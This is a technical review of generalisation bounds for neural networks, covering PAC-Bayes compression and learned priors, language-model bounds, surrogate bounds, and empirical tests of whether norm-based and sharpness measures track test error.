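The theorem covers all posteriors at once, so we can search after training for the rescaling that gives the smallest divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that this rescaling is unique when the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. The search typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its value and halved the bound. They tried it on MNIST networks of 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters, whose test errors averaged 2.5 per cent, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million parameters and a test error of 14 per cent. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. A better-chosen prior could reduce the divergence much further.

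### Priors learned from data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. One can split the training set, train a network on one part, centre the prior on that network, and compute the bound using the other part. The posterior then needs to move only a short distance from the prior.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used such priors in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*. Göring and colleagues list that paper's MNIST bound as about 2.3 per cent, for a randomised network with a test error of about 1.4 per cent. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* applied the same technique to compressed networks, and its CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2 to 16.6 per cent.

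The improvement is large, but most of the learning now happens when the prior is trained. Bazinet and colleagues ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, using 60 or 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set to train the prior. The bound was 14.0 per cent and the test error was 11.3 per cent. The divergence between the posterior and the prior was 1.6 nats, so the two were almost the same. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) concludes that with deeper networks such a bound amounts to testing the prior on held-out data.

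Lampert and colleagues learn the prior from the same examples they use to compute the bound. This is valid if we can limit how much the prior depends on those examples, which they do with differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small factor, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual way to achieve this is to cap each example's influence on every step of SGD and add random noise to the step. Lampert and colleagues proved explicit limits on the max-information of such methods, which measures how strongly a method's output depends on its data. The PAC-Bayes theorem then holds if we add the max-information to the KL divergence and make the logarithm slightly larger.

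On the ten-category version of MNIST, the private prior lowered the bound from 32.5 to 23.3 per cent for a network with 1.2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, it gave a bound of 75.7 per cent for a network with 13.2 million parameters, whereas a prior chosen without data gave a vacuous bound. The tables report training error instead of test error, and the CIFAR-10 network's training error was 64.8 per cent. The penalty the bound adds to the training error is therefore small, but the noise that makes the prior private also leaves a network that misclassifies most images, while an ordinary network of this kind classifies more than 80 per cent correctly.

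### What had to change for language models

The theorems so far assume that the loss has a maximum and that the examples are independent. Neither assumption holds for a language model, because its loss in bits has no maximum and each token depends on the text before it.

The usual cure for the unlimited loss is to mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a small number α, the new probability of each token is

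(1 − α) × the model's probability + α/V

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.001, the maximum is 25.6 bits. The penalty for a bounded loss is the earlier square root multiplied by the range of the loss, so this wide range makes the penalty large. A square root of 0.1 would add 10 percentage points to the bound for a classifier, and here it adds more than 2.5 bits.

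The simplest way to deal with dependence between tokens is to treat each long sequence of text as one example, as in the GPT-2 bounds of Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues. This wastes most of the data. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,000. With 28 billion bits of description and only 2 billion sequences, the penalty is about 56 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so the bound is vacuous. If we could count every token as an example, the penalty would be 1.8 bits.

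In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed versions of models with billions of parameters, including Meta's LLaMA 2. For each token, they take the difference between the actual loss and the loss expected given the preceding text. These differences average zero whatever the preceding text was, so they form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality bounds their average in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality does for independent quantities. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the training text, not new passages.

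Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced the maximum loss with the variance of the loss. Few tokens have a loss near the 25-bit maximum, so the variance gives a much smaller penalty. They applied the result to models that follow the Chinchilla rule, which keeps the number of parameters per training token constant as models grow. The loss of larger models varies less, and they lose less accuracy when stored at a few bits per parameter, so the bound on the generalization gap shrinks with size.

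These models have fewer parameters than training tokens, so their bounds need much less compression per parameter than bounds for image classifiers do. For over-parameterised networks, every method above requires heavy compression, added noise or a prior that already contains most of what the network learns.

### Bounds for the unmodified network

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* gives a guarantee for the network people actually use, without adding noise or compressing it, and the bound takes little computation. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions chosen independently of the training set, counts the training images in each region, and calculates a penalty from the counts. Khoat Than and Dat Phan devised the method and evaluated it on 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. ViT-L/16, an image transformer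 with 304 million parameters, had a test error of 20.3 per cent. The bound on its error was 40.1 per cent with regions placed at random and 30.0 per cent with regions based on the ImageNet validation images.

This result has a serious problem. The penalty depends on which regions the pictures fall in, not on their labels or on the network. With random regions, it is 36.7 points for every network in the study. The theorem assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, so it should also hold for random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on random ImageNet labels to a training error of 4.8 per cent. The theorem would limit that network's test error to about 41 per cent, but the actual figure was 99.9 per cent.

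Unless the proof relies on a condition that the theorem leaves out, the theorem is therefore false as stated. Judging by its outline, the proof seems to go wrong by averaging over data sets as if the trained network were fixed, although the network was chosen to suit the data. The small numbers cannot count as guarantees until someone resolves this. Bazinet and colleagues do not raise this objection, but they computed the bound for their own unmodified networks, placing the regions differently, and obtained 86.6 per cent on MNIST and 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. A norm-based bound for the same CIFAR-10 network was 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent.

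One method uses a second network, a surrogate, for which a good bound is available. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the surrogate makes a mistake too or the two networks disagree. The original's test error is therefore at most the surrogate's test error plus the rate of disagreement. We can estimate that rate from unlabelled inputs that neither network was trained on.

Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate. For CIFAR-10, their compressed surrogate was a network pre-trained on half of the training set, plus a correction that took only about 30 bytes to describe. It had a test error of 15.0 per cent and a bound of 20.2 per cent. The bound for the original network, a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8 per cent, was 35.1 per cent because the two networks disagreed so often. The best results came from the simplest surrogate, which they trained on a random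 subset of the examples and tested on the rest, as in a test-set bound. This gave a bound of 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 1.8 per cent on MNIST for a network with a test error of 0.5 per cent.

The experiments also included language models that classify product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, the test loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, not far below the maximum. The compressed surrogate for GPT-2 was considerably worse than the original.

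Göring and colleagues use a surrogate that needs no training of its own. The last hidden layer of a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar lists tend to belong to the same category. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new picture the most common label among the training pictures whose lists are closest to its own. The method divides the training set into five parts and trains a network on four of them. The bound on the error of the network trained on everything is then the sum of three measured quantities, each with an allowance for chance:

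- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the part left out,
- the rate at which that classifier disagrees with the network trained on four parts,
- the rate at which that network disagrees with the one trained on everything, measured on unlabelled pictures.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three quantities were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. With the allowances, the bound was 12.4 per cent, and the test error was 4.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the bound was 44.6 per cent and the test error 19.4 per cent. Göring and colleagues know of no earlier non-vacuous bound on CIFAR-100 for an unmodified network. A small transformer trained on the same data had a test error of 37.1 per cent and a vacuous bound of 99.3 per cent. All three quantities were large for the transformer, which changed 35 per cent of its predictions when one part of the data was missing.

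The CIFAR-10 results of the various methods compare as follows.

| Method | Network that the bound covers | Test error | Bound | Were examples held out from some of the training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private prior (Lampert and colleagues) | 13.2 million parameters, with noise | not given (training error 64.8%) | 75.7% | No |
| Compression, prior chosen without data (*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds*) | Compressed network | not given | 58.2% | No |
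| Compressed surrogate (Bazinet and colleagues) | Unmodified ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 35.1% | Yes |
| Surrogate with noise (Bazinet and colleagues) | Unmodified ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 28.1% | Yes |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset (Bazinet and colleagues) | Unmodified ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Yes |
| Compression, prior learned from data (*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds*) | Compressed network | not given | 16.6% | Yes |
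| Prior learned from data (Bazinet and colleagues) | ResNet-18 with noise | 11.3% | 14.0% | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours (Göring and colleagues) | Unmodified ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% | Yes |

Every bound below 58 per cent relies on examples that some stage of the training did not use. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their proof belongs to the tradition of held-out testing. Their method has labels for the held-out part, so it could directly measure the error of the network trained on the other four parts and get a smaller bound without the nearest-neighbour classifier. They include the classifier to find out where the errors come from. For a reader who only wants a tight bound, a plain test on 10,000 fresh labelled pictures gives a tighter one.

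## Does a non-vacuous bound explain why a network generalises?

Dziugaite and Roy argued that a bound must be non-vacuous to explain generalisation, but being non-vacuous is not enough. Testing on held-out data gives a lower figure for the error than the bounds described so far, yet it does not explain why the network does well.

### Held-out data as a benchmark

The ResNet-18 that Bazinet and colleagues certified misclassified about 584 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The largest error rate at which 584 or fewer mistakes would still occur at least 1 per cent of the time is about 6.4 per cent. This is an upper bound on the network's error rate at 99 per cent confidence, and no valid bound that uses only the count can be lower. At the same confidence, the bound obtained through a compressed surrogate was 35.1 per cent. For the surrogate itself, the compression bound was 20.2 per cent,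 and a held-out test would have given a bound of 15.8 per cent.

Holding out data for testing is less attractive when labels are scarce, because it leaves fewer examples for training. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) found that, on data sets of around 30 examples, PAC-Bayes bounds that used all the data were competitive with a common type of test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

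*Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) proves a general version of the held-out guarantee. A network with a low error on held-out examples will have a low test error regardless of its capacity, the stability of the training method or how sharply the loss rises around its weights. The theorem also accounts for using the same held-out set to choose the best of many networks. With 10,000 held-out examples, the countable-hypothesis bound limits the gap between held-out and test error to 3.4 percentage points for a billion candidates at once, at 95 per cent confidence.

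The candidates may depend on the training data in any way, so they could be, for example, the networks saved after each pass through the training set. They must not depend on the held-out data, so if someone uses the held-out score to guide a search over training settings, the count has to include every network the search could have reached.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a decision tree that made 584 mistakes would get the same 6.4 per cent. *Generalization in Deep Learning* conjectures that deep learning generalises partly because people use a validation set to search for good models. That may explain how people find a good network among the candidates, but it doesn't explain why any of the candidates are good.

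The same paper points out that every generalisation bound has the form "if the penalty is small, the gap is small", so a network with a small gap may still have a large penalty. For example, a training method could return an excellent network for the data set we have and a useless one for any other. The method is extremely unstable, yet our network generalises, so stability cannot be necessary for generalisation. Compressibility is not necessary either, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, does not claim that it is.

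### Which network does the guarantee cover?

Many non-vacuous bounds hold only for a network related to the one people use, such as a compressed or noisy version. Wilson correctly points out that, contrary to common belief, PAC-Bayes bounds can cover ordinary networks with fixed weights. But for an over-parameterised network, the resulting bound is usually vacuous unless researchers switch to a related network with a shorter description.

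A guarantee for a surrogate network extends to the original if we add a limit on how often the two disagree, as in the surrogate bounds of Bazinet and colleagues. Their compressed surrogate got 15.0 per cent of the test pictures wrong and the original 5.8 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least 9 per cent. The surrogate's error and the disagreement therefore add up to at least 24 per cent, about four times the original's error, before any allowance for chance. More data cannot remove this gap, so a weak surrogate can never give a tight guarantee for a strong network by this method.

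A guarantee for a related network does not extend to the original unless someone has bounded how often the two disagree on new pictures. Similar weights or equal training errors are not enough, because the networks may still differ on them. For noisy networks, a majority vote among many random draws has at most twice the average error of a single draw, because the vote can be wrong on a picture only if at least half of the draws are wrong on it. This result needs no extra data, but it does not bound the original network's error either.

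Lotfi's group left open whether the compressed network's error limits the uncompressed network's error. Wilson replies that networks trained in a small random subspace, like theirs, often perform nearly as well as uncompressed networks, so the bounds often apply to a network worth using.

The published CIFAR-10 figures suggest otherwise for their best bound without a learned prior. That bound was 58.2 per cent, with a compressed file of 1.2 KB, or about 9,800 bits. Working backwards through the PAC-Bayes theorem, we can infer that the compressed network misclassified about 32 per cent of its training pictures, whereas ordinary networks fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. Carrying the bound over to the ResNet-18 above would add at least 26 points for disagreement, assuming that the compressed network does no better on new pictures than on its training pictures. The resulting bound would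 be about 85 per cent, compared with an error rate of 90 per cent for random guessing.

Learning the prior from part of the training data raises a different difficulty, because the bound's penalty then leaves out that learning. This applies to the MNIST bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls "very tight".

To check how much learning was left after that, Lotfi's group trained a network on 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the examples and centred the prior on it. They then searched for the number of adjustable parameters that gave the best bound when training continued on the remaining examples. The best number was zero on every data set, meaning no further training. The 16.6 per cent bound on CIFAR-10 is therefore the error of a network trained on 80 per cent of the pictures, measured on the other 10,000, plus a margin for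 chance. The group concluded that such a bound shows only that the prior already had a low validation error, and so does not explain generalisation.

Consistent with this, Foong derived a limit on how tight a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds can be on average. When the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the same as an ordinary test-set bound.

Wilson nevertheless cites the 16.6 per cent figure to show how tight these bounds can be. The guarantee is tight, but it doesn't support the view that compressibility explains generalisation, because it contains no information about whether the network trained on 80 per cent of the pictures is compressible. The relevant figure for that view is 58.2 per cent.

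### Is compressibility the explanation?

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* claims that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways neural networks generalise. Zhou and colleagues had been more cautious, writing that a non-vacuous bound shows that the link between compression and generalisation is non-trivial, but that their own bounds were far from tight.

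The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from experiments in which Lotfi's group changed the data or the architecture and measured the effect on the bound, using priors that did not depend on the data. They compared a convolutional network, which is designed to use local patterns in an image, with a fully connected one, which is not. Each had about 500,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When the group shuffled the pixels, which destroys local patterns, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound was worse than that of the fully connected network, which shuffling did not harm.

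A network whose design takes account of rotation was more compressible than an ordinary network of the same size on rotated digits, but not on upright digits. With random labels, the bound was 100 per cent at every setting tried.

A held-out test would have shown these differences in error too. The compression results also show that the error varies with the length of the trained network's description, which one can measure using the training data alone.

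The group also used a compressed network to encode the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels. The network file and the bits needed to recover the labels from its predictions took 8.6 KB in total, compared with 20.3 KB for the raw labels. Random labels would allow almost no saving, so this is direct evidence that the real labels have structure that a neural network can capture in few bits.

The bounds were also used to test a rival explanation, that the random noise in SGD steers training towards networks that generalise. Training on all the examples at every step removes that noise. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the bound was 11.6 per cent with the noise and 11.2 per cent without it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 74.7 per cent with the noise and 75.3 per cent without it. Similar upper bounds do not prove that the networks generalise equally well, particularly when the bounds are this high. Wilson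 cites more direct evidence, an experiment in which large networks trained without the noise did nearly as well on new data.

In *Position*, a critique of many measures of generalisation, Zhang and Louis (2025) split the compression bound into its two terms and recomputed it for different numbers of training examples, n. The first term, the compressed network's training error, was large and rose towards that network's test error as n grew. The second term depends on the KL divergence, which here is the length of the compressed file. The divergence stayed almost flat as n grew on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, including when they allowed the CIFAR-10 network 10,000 adjustable values instead of 3,500.

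Zhang and Louis conclude that a low bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. Modern networks often have almost no training error, so a bound that includes a large training error arguably measures how good the compression scheme is, rather than what makes the original network generalise. They add that a flat KL term cannot reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data.

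The CIFAR-10 calculation supports their objection about the training error. About 32 of the bound's 58.2 percentage points are training error. If the same 1.2 KB file had described a network with no training errors, the theorem would have given a bound of about 13 per cent. So the bound is loose mostly because the compressed network fits the training data poorly.

Training changes only 3,500 numbers in that network, and there are 50,000 examples, so it behaves like a small classical model. Such a model can fit a small training set, but its training error rises towards its test error as the set grows. Classical theory already predicts a small gap between the two errors in this case. The open question was why networks that make no training errors still do well on new pictures.

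The flat KL term is less damaging, because the method's design largely determines its size. The method rounds each adjustable value to one of a few levels. With seven levels, each value takes at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, so 3,500 values take at most about 9,800 bits plus a small overhead, which is about the length of the published file. If the number of values stays the same, the file length can hardly change with the content or number of the images.

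The difficulty of the task affects the KL term through the number of values the search chooses. The best bounds of Lotfi's group used 1,000 values for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. A fairer test of the KL term would repeat that search at each training set size.

Even if the objection about training error is right, it applies to only one way of measuring compressibility, and Wilson's case is broader. The theorem establishes that a network with a short description and a low training error will generalise. The explanation also depends on the empirical claim that training finds such networks. Wilson argues that it does, because simple, compressible solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that overfit. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, which generalised about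 as well as networks trained with SGD. He adds that larger networks seem to favour simple solutions more strongly, and calls the reason an open question.

The dispute would be much closer to settled if someone found a short description of a network that fits the training data and gives nearly the same answers as the original. On CIFAR-10, a 0.9 KB file for a network with no training errors would give a bound of 10 per cent. Present methods fall far short of this. Lotfi's group compressed their CIFAR-10 network by deleting weights, but they could delete only about half before accuracy dropped sharply. The resulting file was 57.8 KB and the bound was vacuous.

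This failure does not refute the hypothesis, because no procedure can compute the shortest possible description of a network, and the group thinks its own method is unlikely to come close to it. Compressibility is therefore easier to confirm as an explanation than to rule out.

Researchers could also test whether compressibility explains generalisation without finding shorter files. They could train many networks to the same training error on the same data, pick pairs with clearly different test errors, and check whether the better network in each pair has the shorter description. If it often has the longer one, something other than compressibility, at least as they measured it, must account for the difference. If it nearly always has the shorter one, they would still have to show that compressibility is the cause, for example by penalising description length during training and checking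 that test error falls while training error stays the same.

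## Do bounds rise and fall with the real test error?

Even a vacuous bound may give evidence about why networks generalise if it rises and falls with the real test error. Researchers test this consistency by changing one thing about training, such as the number of examples, the depth of the network or the learning rate. They then check whether the bound and the test error change in the same direction and at a similar rate.

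A network that trains for longer usually fits its examples more closely, so a measure could predict test error merely by reflecting how far training had gone. Researchers therefore train every network to the same loss or the same margin, not for the same number of steps. They also exclude measures that use held-out labels, which would pass easily. When the test compares only rankings, multiplying a bound by a thousand leaves the order of the networks unchanged, so the test works for vacuous bounds. It works equally well for generalisation measures that have no theorem behind them.

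### Bounds built from the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds replace the number of weights with their size. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky published a well-known one in 2017, and Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues published a similar one in 2018. Both have this form:

test error ≤ share of training examples with a margin below γ + penalty

The margin is the amount by which the score of the correct category exceeds the next highest score, and γ is a threshold that we can choose. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty of Neyshabur and colleagues is

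( B·L·√h / (γ·√n) ) × ( ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ ) × D

Here B is the length of the longest input, L is the number of layers and W_k is the table of weights in layer k. The spectral norm ‖W_k‖ is the largest factor by which that layer's weights can lengthen a vector. D measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values Z_k:

D = √( sum over layers of ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² )

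The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky contains the same product of spectral norms but measures the distance differently, which removes the factor L√h.

The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how sensitive the network is to its input. A ReLU unit never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the scores of two images differ by at most the difference between the images times the product. The product is 32 for five layers of spectral norm 2 and 243 for five layers of spectral norm 3. If a network's margins are large compared with the product, small changes to its weights don't change its answers, so it takes fewer bits to describe.

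### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a penalty with √n in the denominator actually shrinks as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST digits, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ set to 10, the first term of the bound is then at most 1 per cent, so the penalty makes up nearly all of the bound.

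The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error to 37 per cent of what it was and makes the bounds nearly five times as large.

The bounds grow because the weight norms grow with n. The product of spectral norms rose in proportion to n, so even after division by √n, this factor alone makes the bounds grow like √n. The distance from initialisation also rose, at least as fast as n^0.4. The first layer contributed most to both increases. A penalty based on the number of parameters avoids this problem because that number stays fixed as n grows, whereas norms add a hidden dependence on n to the numerator.

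Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to rescue the bounds:

- **A larger threshold γ.** They set γ to the median margin on the training data. The median margin grew only as n^0.2, so the bounds still grew as n^0.48. This choice also makes the first term 50 per cent, because half the training examples fall below the median.
- **A different reference point.** Perhaps SGD always ends up in one small region far from the starting weights, in which case the bound could measure distance from the centre of that region. But the distance between the weights learned from two separate samples of data grew with n in much the same way. So did the distance between two runs on the same data in a different order.
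- **A different loss.** The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, can always be lowered a little by making the scores larger, so the weights never settle. With a squared-error loss they can settle, yet the distance and the spectral norms still grew at least as fast as n^0.3.

Nagarajan and Kolter found no strong evidence for another possible explanation, that training raises the scores only in a tiny neighbourhood of each training picture. If it did, the training margins would be misleadingly large, and a bound that relies on them would be loose even though the network's answers were simple. In the experiments, the average difference between training and test margins shrank as n^−0.33 and was far below 10 for large n. Nagarajan repeats this conclusion in his thesis. He and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can fail.

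The size of the effect depends on how the network is trained, as these growth rates show.

| Network and batch size | Test error changes as | Bounds change as |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 1,024 units, batch size 1 | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 or faster |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.07 |
| Batch size 32 | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 |

With batches of 32 the bounds fall, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make each step noisier, which carries the weights further from their initial values. When they kept n at 16,384 and reduced the batch size, the test error fell slightly while the bounds rose about a hundredfold.

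These experiments used small networks and MNIST, and few people train with a batch size of 1. The claim that norm-based bounds grow with the amount of training data therefore holds only in some settings. The weaker claim that they fall more slowly than the test error also holds with larger batches and for a shallow network.

Another experiment, by Nagarajan and Kolter, suggests why distance is a poor guide to test error. They trained two networks from the same starting weights on different data, then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. All of these had the same test error as the two endpoints. Weights can therefore be far apart without affecting test error, so a bound that grows with distance can rise when the test error does not.

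### Comparing 40 measures on thousands of networks

A measure that fails to track test error under one kind of change may still track it under others. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures. The researchers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second data set of house numbers, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

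The group stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded networks that never reached that loss. They did not use data augmentation because many networks could not reach this loss with it.

They scored each measure by Kendall's τ. For every pair of networks, the measure gets +1 if it ranks the two in the same order as their generalisation gaps and −1 if it ranks them the other way, and τ is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the measure ranks every pair in the wrong order.

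A measure can score well on τ just by tracking a single setting. In these experiments deeper networks had smaller gaps, so a measure that recorded only depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would get 0.362. The group therefore added a second score, which computes τ separately for each of the seven settings, comparing only networks that differ in that setting alone, and averages the seven results. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this score.

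| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms, with distance from initialisation (spectral bound) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
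| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The real gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound did worst in this table, on average ranking networks in the wrong order for all seven settings. This is partly because of dropout, which usually reduces the gap but seems to make the weights larger. The bound also got the effect of depth almost exactly backwards, with a score of −0.908.

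The path norm did much better. It is the square root of a sum over all paths from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. Rescaling a hidden unit can change the PAC-Bayes divergence by any amount, but it doesn't change the path norm because every path's product stays the same.

Sharpness was the most successful measure. It is high when a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, is enough to raise the training error to 10 per cent. The sharpness bound is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound, because it allows for the worst change in the weights instead of averaging over random changes. Yet the original version of the sharpness bound ranked the networks better, with τ of 0.400 against 0.293, so a tighter bound is not necessarily more consistent with the test error.

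A learning rate might lower both a measure and the test error, making the two move together with no direct link between them. To test for this, the group also calculated how much information a measure's ranking still gives about the gap after accounting for any two of the seven settings. Sharpness again scored highest, although the amount was small. The spectral bound also scored respectably, because the test ignores direction and a measure that reliably ranks networks in the wrong order still carries information about the gap.

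Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small convolutional networks, two image data sets and only seven settings. They call their method a small step towards identifying causes. Their main experiment also kept the data fixed, so it could not detect the failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had found.

### Judging a measure by its worst case

A measure that is right about learning rates and wrong about depth may still have a respectable average score, even though it does not explain generalisation in networks of different depths. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is only as good as its worst predictions, and proposes scoring a measure by its worst result.

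They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, width, depth, training set size and data set. An "environment" is a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as networks with three and four layers that are otherwise alike. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, giving 100 pairs of networks per environment. A measure's error rate in an environment is the share of these pairs for which it predicts the wrong direction of change, with larger differences counting for more. They made no comparison where the real difference was too small to distinguish from random variation.

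The study covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons. For each measure, there was at least one environment in which it got the direction wrong every time, so none did better than random guessing in the worst case.

The results for single settings are more useful:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some bounds built from Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow and narrow networks.
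- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure, which takes account of the size of each weight, did well on the change from three layers to four and failed completely on the change from four to five. Nearly all its failures came from CIFAR-10.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the spectral bound and the distance from initialisation usually ranked networks with different learning rates in the wrong order. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two populations of networks differ. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and none of theirs did, and they also combined the two data sets and filtered out random variation. In both studies, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness do well on average and the product of spectral norms does badly. But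 if changing the population of networks can affect a measure's performance this much, a good score in one study is weak evidence that the measure will do well on other networks.

Under the worst-case standard, a measure that is right in hundreds of environments and wrong in one gets the same score as a measure that is always wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues use the score to find failures, so that one can then ask under what conditions a measure works. For example, several measures were reliable in 90 per cent of the SVHN environments.

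A correct bound can depend on something that has no effect on the error. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two categories using the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. One valid bound on its error grows with the length of its weight vector. Halving all the weights after training does not change the error, because the classifier's answers depend only on the sign of its score. But the bound no longer applies, since some margins are now below 1. The length of the weight vector reflects how hard the data were to separate, but it does not cause the error.

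### Changes that should make no difference

That example suggests a stricter test, which is to change the training in a way that hardly affects the network's performance and check whether the measure also hardly changes. Zhang and Louis applied this test to a wide range of measures. One of their main cases is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. They compared SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each weight.

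| Training | Path norm with little data | As the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | about 0.1 | goes down and up |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error was similar in all three cases. Corrupting some of the labels moved the path norm in opposite directions at Adam learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. SGD showed a similar reversal between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1. Someone who had run only one of these experiments could have concluded that the path norm rises with the difficulty of the data, or that it falls, depending on the learning rate.

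The path norm also kept growing after the network had fitted all its training examples, which took about 114 passes through the data with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. The test error stayed at a similar level during this growth. Zhang and Louis think that Adam goes on enlarging the network's output scores, which lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing many answers. They also point to linear regression, where many solutions fit the data exactly and the same norm can level off or keep changing as n grows, depending on which solution the training method finds.

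To summarise such effects, they compared networks whose test errors lay within one percentage point of each other and computed how much each measure typically differed between two of them. The typical difference was 9 per cent for a PAC-Bayes measure that allows for the size of each weight. It was a factor of 1.7 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure, 2.9 for the path norm, 4 for the distance from initialisation and about 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms. The parameter count did not vary at all, so a stable measure is not necessarily a good one.

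The standard PAC-Bayes measure can also fail to reflect differences between datasets. It is roughly the length of the weight vector, divided by the amount of noise the weights tolerate and by √n. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same training settings. The test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell with n at a different rate on each. The measure fell as n grew, as it should, but its curve was nearly the same for all three datasets.

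### Rescaling a network without changing it

The networks compared so far may compute different functions even when they have the same test error. The audit avoids this problem with an exact argument. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. In an idealised network of this type, multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number c does not change any output.

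The loss is then the same at the weights w and at c·w, but the slope at c·w is 1/c times as steep, since one has to move c times as far to produce the same change. Suppose a step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes w to w − η·g, where g is the slope at w. Start instead from c·w and use the learning rate c²·η. The new weights are

c·w − c²·η·(g/c) = c·(w − η·g)

This is c times the result of the ordinary step, so the two networks compute the same function after this step and every later one.

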